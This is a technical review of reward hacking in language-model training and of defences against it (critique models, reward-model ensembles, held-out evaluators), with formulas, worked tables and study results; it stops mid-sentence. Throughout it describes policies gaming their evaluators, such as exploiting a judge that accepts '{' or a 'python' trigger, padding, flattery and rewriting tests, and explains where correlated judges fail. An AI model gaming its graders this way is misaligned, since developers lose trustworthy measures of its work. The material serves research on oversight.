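# Critique models, reward ensembles and held-out evaluators as defences against evaluator exploitation

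## What it means to exploit an evaluator, and what a defence must achieve

Evaluator exploitation, more often called reward hacking, occurs when a language model in training learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. The risk exists because developers can rarely measure the quality they want directly. They use a proxy instead, the score given by an evaluator. The evaluator can be a person, an answer-checking program, a reward model (a network that uses preference data to give each output a numerical score) or an LLM judge (a language model acting as grader). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the difference between an output's value to the developers and its score. They attribute a range of misbehaviour to this gap, including padded answers, flattery and rewriting the tests that a program has to pass.

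### Training on scores

The policy is the model being trained. At each step it writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, described step by step in Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the evaluator is a reward model. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one annotators prefer. The reward model then scores new answers that no annotator has seen.

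Training reinforces an evaluator's mistakes along with good work, as the arithmetic of one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows. If the evaluator accepts one of eight answers to a hard maths problem, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward (0.125) from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.354). The accepted answer gets a weight of about +2.5 and each of the others about −0.35, whatever the reason the evaluator accepted it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, audited a small LLM judge that accepts "{" as a correct answer on 63% of maths problems. If seven honest attempts fail and the judge accepts "{" as the eighth answer, training pushes the policy towards "{" just as strongly as it would towards a correct solution.

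An error of this kind does harm only if the policy sometimes triggers it. The exploitable gap is therefore the set of outputs that an evaluator overrates and that the policy can learn to produce. Lyu and colleagues quantify this with a pattern's "exposure", which is the number of answers sampled per step, times the share that follow the pattern, times the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern (the share of bad outputs it accepts). With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 80% of the time is rewarded about twice per step. In their main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. They had to plant the patterns in the starting policy to observe this, because only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fell into any of their 14 pattern families. The result therefore explains which loophole a policy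 comes to exploit, but is much weaker evidence of how often a small model finds one unaided.

### Measuring optimization pressure

The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator is best-of-n selection, which requires no training. The policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. A larger n makes the search more likely to find both good answers and answers that the evaluator overrates.

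The usual scale for this pressure is KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For a policy π and a starting model π₀, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that π produces. It is zero when the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

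which gives 0 for n = 1, about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The formula works when outputs almost never repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence for small sets of possible outputs, where the exact value levels off and the formula keeps climbing.

### The gold-evaluator experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens as optimization pressure grows. The researchers needed to measure true quality many times, and human labels cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, and then optimized a policy against each proxy by best-of-n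 and by reinforcement learning. The gold evaluator scored the results, but its scores were not used as a reward.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose for a while, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, measured in standard deviations of gold scores, with the starting policy at zero. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast further optimization reduces that improvement. Both depend on the method and the size of the proxy, except that under reinforcement learning a single α fits proxies of every size. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, while the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines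 more gently. The researchers chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held at n = 60,000.

A worked case with invented coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, gives these values for best-of-n:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score R | αd, the gold score if β were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.94 |
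| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

Quality peaks at 147 candidates. A developer who watched only the proxy score would continue to 60,000 candidates and end up with about two thirds of the peak quality.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot make the gold score fall. If the noise had the same variance as the gold score, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real, and the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which is consistent with this explanation.

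Scores for individual answers are less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A gold evaluator also only approximates quality, and it makes errors.

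Later work supports this general pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. Its analysis puts the sensible KL budget at roughly the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the budget by only about 2.3 nats. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model was trained on maths problems with an LLM judge in place of the reward model. Its reward rose while the accuracy of its answers, measured by an exact checker, fell.

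Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the policy's reward based on its KL divergence from the initial policy. This limits how strongly the policy is optimised against the evaluator but does not correct the evaluator's errors. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had an effect similar to early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is not a suitable measure for comparing the two methods.

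### What the three defences change

A second model, the critic, points out flaws in the policy's output, and the evaluator reads this critique before scoring the output. In the debate training of Kenton and colleagues, the critic earns reward when the judge sides against the answer, which encourages it to find mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss. The evaluator can also be a person, as with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code. Critiques do not change the evaluator's own judgement, and they can themselves mislead it.

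*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the gold-evaluator design but replaced the single proxy with several reward models. A developer can average the models' scores or take the lowest, so an output that one model overrates gains little unless the others overrate it too. Ensembles are weak against errors that every member makes on the same output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine LLM judges provided about as much independent information as two.

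The third defence changes which evaluator gives the reward, and when. A held-out evaluator grades the policy's outputs but gives no reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on one judge's scores and had three stronger judges grade the same outputs. Held-out grades help only if somebody acts on them, for instance by stopping the run. Rotation changes the evaluator, its prompt or its criteria during training, to keep the policy from exploiting any single error for long. A related practice is to retrain the reward model on fresh data. Gao and colleagues roughly estimated from their curve that splitting a run into k rounds, with retraining between them, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and retraining doesn't remove any loss that ordinary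 noise causes through α.

### Closed, narrowed, found later or moved

At best, a defence closes the gap, so that the policy gains nothing from bad outputs however hard it is trained. The evaluator doesn't have to be perfect for this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built a checker that accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", and the policy's real performance collapsed. When the trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the trigger, and the run came close to one with a correct checker.

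A defence narrows a gap when it makes the evaluator's errors rarer or less harmful, but exploiting them is still rewarded. In the worked case above, halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak gold score to 1.6 and moves the peak from 4 nats to 16, but the gold score still declines after the peak.

The policy may also just find the gap later. Setting α = 0.4 and β = 0.05 moves the peak to 16 nats as well, but its height stays at 0.8. Training takes longer to go wrong but achieves nothing extra before it does. The delay can still be useful if the developer knows when to stop.

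Finally, the gap can move, so that the policy stops exploiting one error and starts exploiting another. Delay and movement often occur together. When Lyu and colleagues reran two training runs with a rule that rejected the previously exploited pattern, exploitation began 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other, through a different pattern.

To distinguish these outcomes, a study needs a gold evaluator that scores the policy's outputs throughout training, both with and without the defence. Both runs must continue well past the point where the undefended one goes wrong. In the worked case, the gold score is still rising at n = 10, so a study that stopped there would report no problem under any of the three settings. Detecting movement requires a further measurement, because a single gold score cannot show which errors the policy is using. Lyu and colleagues counted, every ten steps, the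 outputs in each pattern family that the judge accepted but a hidden answer checker marked wrong. For open-ended tasks, Mahmoud and colleagues take the grading criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the last check and compute the share that all three outside judges reject. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one, so by this measure the stronger judge narrowed the gap but did not close it.

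The gold evaluator must also resist exploitation by the policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained policies against one set of preference models, checked them with another, and cautioned that the two sets might fail together. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has since confirmed that worry. Its 8-billion-parameter policy learned outputs that also fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Exact checkers are safer where they exist, which is largely why so many of these experiments use mathematics.

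### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually choose evaluators by their accuracy on a fixed set of examples. For reward models, accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains. It is easy to measure and somewhat informative. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up about equally well under optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy correlated weakly with the quality of the resulting policy, though reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

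A test set counts each error once, but training makes the errors that the policy can reproduce more frequent. A false positive on one output in ten thousand barely changes an accuracy figure, yet the policy can learn to exploit it until it dominates a training run. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of those studies, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a maths benchmark only from about 76% to 72%, because the random mistakes gave the policy no pattern to learn. The "python" trigger, which is perfectly predictable, reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

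A more accurate evaluator can be easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that model-based checkers of maths answers beat rule-based ones on static tests but were more vulnerable in training. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies on hard problems against two related judges. The judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs, while the one with 0.933 was exploited in one. Across their core runs, they also tested how well measures taken before training separate exploited from unexploited patterns, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974 and low accuracy scored 0.379. The comparison slightly disadvantages accuracy, which gives one number per judge and so cannot rank patterns within a judge, and all the evidence for it comes from one small policy on maths problems with whole-number answers.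 But exposure accounts for how often this particular policy produces the output in question, which a fixed test set does not measure. That frequency changes during training, which is why Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring an evaluator's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and end of training.

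## Theory: which errors survive when evaluators are combined

An ensemble resists exploitation better when its members share fewer errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026) quantify this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* by splitting each score into parts, working out which part survives averaging, and bounding how much of that part a search for high scores can exploit.

### Quality, offset and error

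Suppose J evaluators score an answer a to a prompt x, and the developer has put their scores on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab write the score of evaluator j as

r_j(x, a) = q(x, a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, a)

Here q is the answer's true quality. The offset b_j is evaluator j's average error over the answers that the policy samples for this prompt, and e_j is the rest of its error on this answer, so e_j averages zero over those answers.

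An offset, such as two extra points for every answer to a question, doesn't change how the answers rank, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. Everything the policy can exploit is in e_j. For instance, if an evaluator overrates long answers, e_j is positive for long answers and negative for short ones, so the policy can raise its reward by writing longer answers.

### How much error averaging removes

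The simplest ensemble uses the mean score, and its error is the mean of the members' errors, ē. Assume that every member's error has variance σ² and that the correlation between two members' errors is ρ on average. The variance of a mean of J quantities is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Therefore

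Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance is σ²/J, so four evaluators cut it to a quarter. It stays at σ² however many evaluators are added if their errors are identical (ρ = 1). For values of ρ in between, the variance falls towards ρσ² as evaluators are added.

The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

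J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Averaging n evaluators whose errors have equal variance and a positive pairwise correlation ρ reduces error variance as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. When ρ = 0.5, four evaluators are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it accounts for people from the same household tending to give similar answers.

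Developers often treat disagreement between evaluators as a warning sign. Afrin and Shihab measure it as D, the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. When the members have the same offsets, the expected value of D is σ²((J − 1)/J)(1 − ρ). Adding this to Var(ē), the variance of the mean error, gives σ², the error variance of a typical member. D therefore measures the part of that variance that cancels in the mean, but not the part that remains.

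Evaluators that share errors can agree closely and still be wrong. Take four evaluators whose errors each have variance 1. If 90% of that variance is common to all four, their mean has an error variance of 0.925 and the expected disagreement is only 0.075. If none of it is common, the error variance of the mean falls to 0.25 and the expected disagreement rises to 0.75. The second panel is much safer to optimize against, even though its members disagree ten times as much.

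### Mean, minimum and disagreement penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* sets out the three usual rules for combining scores:

- Mean: (1/J) Σ r_j
- Minimum, or worst case: the lowest r_j
- Mean with a disagreement penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ is a weight the developer chooses

The invented scores below show how the rules differ, with three evaluators and λ = 0.5.

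| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Fools one evaluator | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Fools all three | 0.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

Under the mean, one evaluator that badly overrates the second answer is enough to put it ahead of the honest one. The minimum and the penalty both correct this. The minimum works as long as at least one evaluator does not overrate the answer, but it also gives a good answer a low score whenever any one evaluator does. No rule helps with the third answer, because every evaluator makes the same error and there is no disagreement to penalize.

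A developer who knows the covariances of the members' errors can also weight the members unequally to minimize the variance of the combined error. These weights are larger for members that are accurate and whose errors are least correlated with the others'. The weights still have to add up to 1, so an error of the same size in every member stays the same size in the combined score.

### How much a search can exploit

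Variance describes the error on a typical answer, whereas optimization looks for untypical ones. Take best-of-n selection with K candidates and the ensemble's mean as the proxy score. Write v for the variance of the mean error, and assume that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v (a "sub-Gaussian" error). Leaving the offset aside, Afrin and Shihab show that the ensemble overrates the winner, on average, by at most

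√(2v log K)

The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors z₁, …, z_K. For any positive t, exp(t · max z) is at most the sum of the K terms exp(t · z_k), and by the tail assumption each term has an expected value of at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms gives an expected maximum of at most (log K)/t + tv/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The bound holds even if the candidates are not independent.

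The expected loss in quality relative to the best of the K candidates is at most twice as large, because the ensemble may both overrate the winner and underrate the best candidate.

With σ = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Panel | v | J_eff | Bound at K = 32 | K at which the bound reaches 2.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 32 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 2.08 | 256 |
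| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.86 | 1,024 |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 4 | 1.32 | 1,048,576 |

These upper bounds are fairly loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K with normally distributed errors, and the winner's average overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound.

The last column follows from the formula because, if one evaluator reaches a given bound at K candidates, the ensemble reaches it at K raised to the power J_eff. With four independent evaluators, a search can cover about a million candidates before reaching the bound that one evaluator reaches at 32. With ρ = 0.5, the limit for the same bound is 1,024 candidates, however many evaluators are combined. Averaging therefore narrows the gap described in the previous section for any given amount of search, but more search widens it again.

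Averaging also changes which errors the search finds, because as the panel grows, errors that its members share make up more of what remains for the policy to exploit. Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of a common part and a private part, both normally distributed and independent of quality, with ρ = 0.5. The common part then makes up half of the error variance for a single evaluator, 80% for a four-member panel (0.5 out of 0.625) and 94% for a sixteen-member panel. On average, it makes up the same share of the winner's overrating.

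### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas require scores on a common scale. If one reward model's scores vary twice as much as the others', it dominates the mean, and part of the measured disagreement is just a difference in units. Converting scores to ranks does not make their sum meaningful, so Afrin and Shihab recommend fitting each evaluator's scale on separate data with a common target.

The assumption about the error's tail matters more. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no gain in quality. The proof constructs a policy that gives outputs scoring above a threshold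 s a total probability of about c/s. This adds about c to the average score however large s is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as s grows. Averaging J evaluators divides each one's error by J, but a heavy-tailed error remains heavy-tailed after division, so averaging doesn't prevent this failure, whereas limiting the scores does.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. For one of them, they searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by 0.026, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13 nats. They warn that later reward models may differ. Their reassuring result for light tails also requires the error to be independent of quality, which they think is probably untrue in practice.

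Even with light tails, a developer may be unable to estimate v. Suppose every member of a panel overrates answers with an invented citation by 5 points, and the starting policy writes such an answer once in a million attempts. This shared error adds only 0.000025 to the error variance, and an audit of a few thousand answers would almost certainly miss it. But for the tail assumption to hold, v must be at least 25/(2 log 1,000,000), or about 0.9. A bound computed from the covariances would therefore be wrong, even though the covariances could look excellent.

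A policy in training can learn to write the invented citation every time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the square-root bound to trained policies: if a reward is sub-Gaussian under the starting policy, training can raise its average by at most √(2σ² KL). Applied to the panel's error, with v in place of σ², this limits the average overrating to √(2v KL). Always writing the citation requires a KL of log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, and with v = 0.9 the bound is 5, which equals the overrating that the policy achieves. Reinforcement learning often moves a policy much further than 13.8 nats, which makes the bound too large to be reassuring. At 150 nats, a distance that some runs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* exceeded, it allows an overrating of 12 standard deviations even for an unlimited panel with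 ρ = 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to searches that react to earlier scores. The extension requires that, given everything seen so far, the next candidate's error still averages zero and has tails controlled by v. A policy that has learned what the panel overrates violates this condition because its next answer has a positive expected error. Afrin and Shihab say that the result does not cover unrestricted policy training.

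### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, the developer cannot detect shared errors by any analysis of the scores.

The answer that scored 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 in the earlier table could have a quality of 0.5, with all three evaluators overrating it by about 1. It could also have a quality of 1.5, with all three about right. The scores would be the same in both cases.

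The general proof does this for all answers at once. Let h(x, a) be any function that averages zero over the policy's answers to each prompt. Suppose we add h to the quality of every answer and subtract it from every evaluator's error. Each score becomes (q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h), which equals the original score. The new errors still average zero, so they satisfy the model's definitions. The disagreement between evaluators is also unchanged, because h cancels when we subtract one evaluator's error from another's, but the mean error changes from ē to ē − h. Since the scores are identical in both cases, no computation on them can distinguish the two. Adding evaluators or answers doesn't help, because the same substitution works for any number of either.

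Disagreement may still be useful for other purposes, such as choosing which prompts need human labels. In a small pilot of a related idea, Afrin and Shihab trained policies on the prompts where judges disagreed most. This raised a held-out judge's score by 0.023 compared with training on random prompts, but the 95% interval over three training seeds was −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot doesn't show whether the method helps.

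One can get around the proof by assuming more about how errors arise or by bringing in information from outside the panel. Zhao and colleagues' *CARE* (2026) takes the first approach. It models judges' scores as depending on both true quality and hidden confounders that affect several judges together, such as a liking for length or a certain style. With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE's combined scores were more accurate than majority votes or simple averages. However, the method depends on assumptions about the confounders that the scores cannot confirm.

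### What an outside anchor can show

An anchor is a separate measurement of quality, such as an answer checker, a human label or a held-out evaluator. If it is exact, subtracting it from the panel's scores gives the errors, including those the evaluators share.

Most anchors are noisy. Suppose the anchor's score is q + η, where the error η has variance τ² and is independent of the panel's errors. Evaluator j's measured error is then e_j − η, apart from the offset. Every member's measured error contains the same −η, so it looks like a shared error. It adds τ² to the measured variance of the panel's mean error and leaves disagreement between members unchanged. A developer with one noisy anchor will therefore overestimate the shared error and cannot tell by how much.

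A second anchor fixes this if its error η₂ is independent of the first anchor's error η₁ and of the panel's errors. One can then estimate the variance of the panel's mean error ē by measuring that error against each anchor, multiplying the two results for each answer and averaging the products. The product (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) has expected value Var(ē) because its other terms average zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab raised the anchor noise τ² from 0 to 1. The one-anchor estimate rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the two-anchor estimate stayed at 0.62.

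Independent anchors are hard to find. If the two anchors share an error with each other, part of the noise remains in the estimate. The problem is worse if an anchor shares the panel's blind spot. If η₁ equals the panel's common error, subtracting the anchor removes the error that the developer is looking for, so the product no longer contains it, even if the second anchor is perfectly good. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge, and warn against two related language models.

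They also compared two held-out reward models from different families. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on grade-school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to disagree about which answers were better. The panel's estimated loss of quality on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 when measured with one model and 7.3 with the other. Developers most need a reliable held-out model for open-ended tasks, because no exact checker exists for them.

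### A test on real evaluators

Afrin and Shihab ran two main tests of ensembles on real reward models. In the first, panels of one to four reward models picked the best of 32 answers from two small policies, and a held-out reward model stood in for true quality. The four-member panel, drawn from three model families, was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators, which corresponds to an average correlation slightly above 0.5. Compared with a single evaluator, it reduced the overrating of the selected answers from 1.19 to 0.80 for one policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality relative to the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These comparisons don't separate the effect of panel size from that of panel membership, and the held-out model was also a learned model rather than a direct measure of quality.

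The second test avoids both problems. It tried all 31 combinations of five reward models on 320 maths problems and measured quality with an exact checker. All five models together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and they clearly reduced overrating.

The rule for combining the panel's scores made little difference. On the 120 problems reserved for testing, the plain mean selected a correct answer 12 times. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and the covariance-based weights each did so 13 times, *CARE* 11 times, and the evaluator that had looked best beforehand 9 times. None of these differences from the mean is statistically reliable. The policy solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for one of the rules.

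Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify the panel by computing, from real data, a guaranteed limit on the loss of quality without assuming normal tails. Their certificate estimates the error variance from pairs of answers, using two anchors, and adds a margin for sampling error. With 80 pairs, the median estimated variance was 0.017 and the margin was about 0.61. In all 855 cases, the certificate guaranteed only that the loss would not exceed the full range of the quality scale, which was already known without any data. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

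### How correlated real evaluators are

The protection from an ensemble depends on ρ, which several groups have measured, mostly for LLM judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. The average error correlation was 0.39, which caps any panel of such models at the equivalent of about 2.6 independent judges. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and the other four added 0.22. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% for independent judges.

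Choosing models from different companies helped little in that study. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Human annotators did better. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten would be worth four to six independent annotators, though the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

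*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges, which chose the better of two answers on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The ten open-weight judges in the table are five models with two prompts each.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
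| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier judges | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges come from three different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing strong and weak models raised the effective number of independent judges because the two groups' errors were almost uncorrelated (about 0.07).

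However, the effective number is a poor guide for comparing panels that differ in accuracy, because it measures a panel relative to its own members, and σ² differs between panels. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a judge's error variance is accuracy times one minus accuracy, so σ² is about 0.07 for the three frontier judges and about 0.23 for the open-weight judges. Dividing σ² by the effective number gives 0.052 for the three frontier judges and 0.062 for the ten open-weight judges, so the less independent panel is still better on answers like these.

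Larger surveys also find that better models share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate pairs agreed on more of their errors, even after accounting for a shared developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Neither survey explains the trend. Hossain and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning on preferences causes it, but in their small experiment the training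 slightly lowered the correlation.

A policy is usually a language model too, so it can share errors with its evaluators even before it is trained against them. Kim and colleagues show that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same answer itself, which inflates the measured accuracy of weaker models. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' real accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Adding judges similar to the policy would reinforce this bias.

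An average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most in training. Hossain and colleagues constructed an example by keeping the judges' votes fixed and reversing the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the rejected answer. At a reversal rate of 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent, but only 79% of its most widely supported verdicts were correct.

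*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a pool gets the same question wrong. Fifteen frontier models had an average error correlation of 0.46. At that correlation, a standard statistical model predicts that all fifteen would be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3% (16 of 480). The size of this gap is uncertain because it rests on few questions and depends on how the correlation is calculated. But the mean, the minimum and the disagreement penalty all fail on outputs that every evaluator gets wrong, and a policy trained against the panel is rewarded for finding those outputs.

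## Controlled optimization against reward model ensembles

If the theory is right, a policy optimized against an ensemble should do better than one optimized against a single reward model, until it exploits errors the members share. Experiments since 2023 mostly fit this prediction, although the earliest had more optimistic results.

### Five reward models that differ by seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first test of ensembles as a defence in language model training. Coste and colleagues reused the gold-evaluator design, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold evaluator of 7 billion. The gold evaluator labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five proxy reward models, in most runs with 44 million parameters each, on all the labels. The five shared a pretrained model and differed only in random seed, which set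 the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Human annotators agree on only about 60–75% of comparisons, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed at random.

They optimized the policy by best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates (8.4 nats), and by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 3,000 steps. In best-of-n, the ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing disagreement, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

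PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing disagreement reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 for the same result, which made the final policy clearly worse.

With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. The penalty kept the policy from drifting towards outputs that only some members overrated, as it did when optimizing the mean.

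This design suits ensembles in one respect because, unlike human preference data, its labels contained no systematic bias for all five members to learn. The gold evaluator provided the labels, and the reversed ones were chosen at random.

### Members with different pretraining

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from human annotators and reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size had the same architecture and drew on the same corpus of web text, but their random seeds gave them different starting weights and samples of the corpus. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five reward models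 with different pretraining seeds, while a "finetune ensemble" combines five that share one pretrained model.

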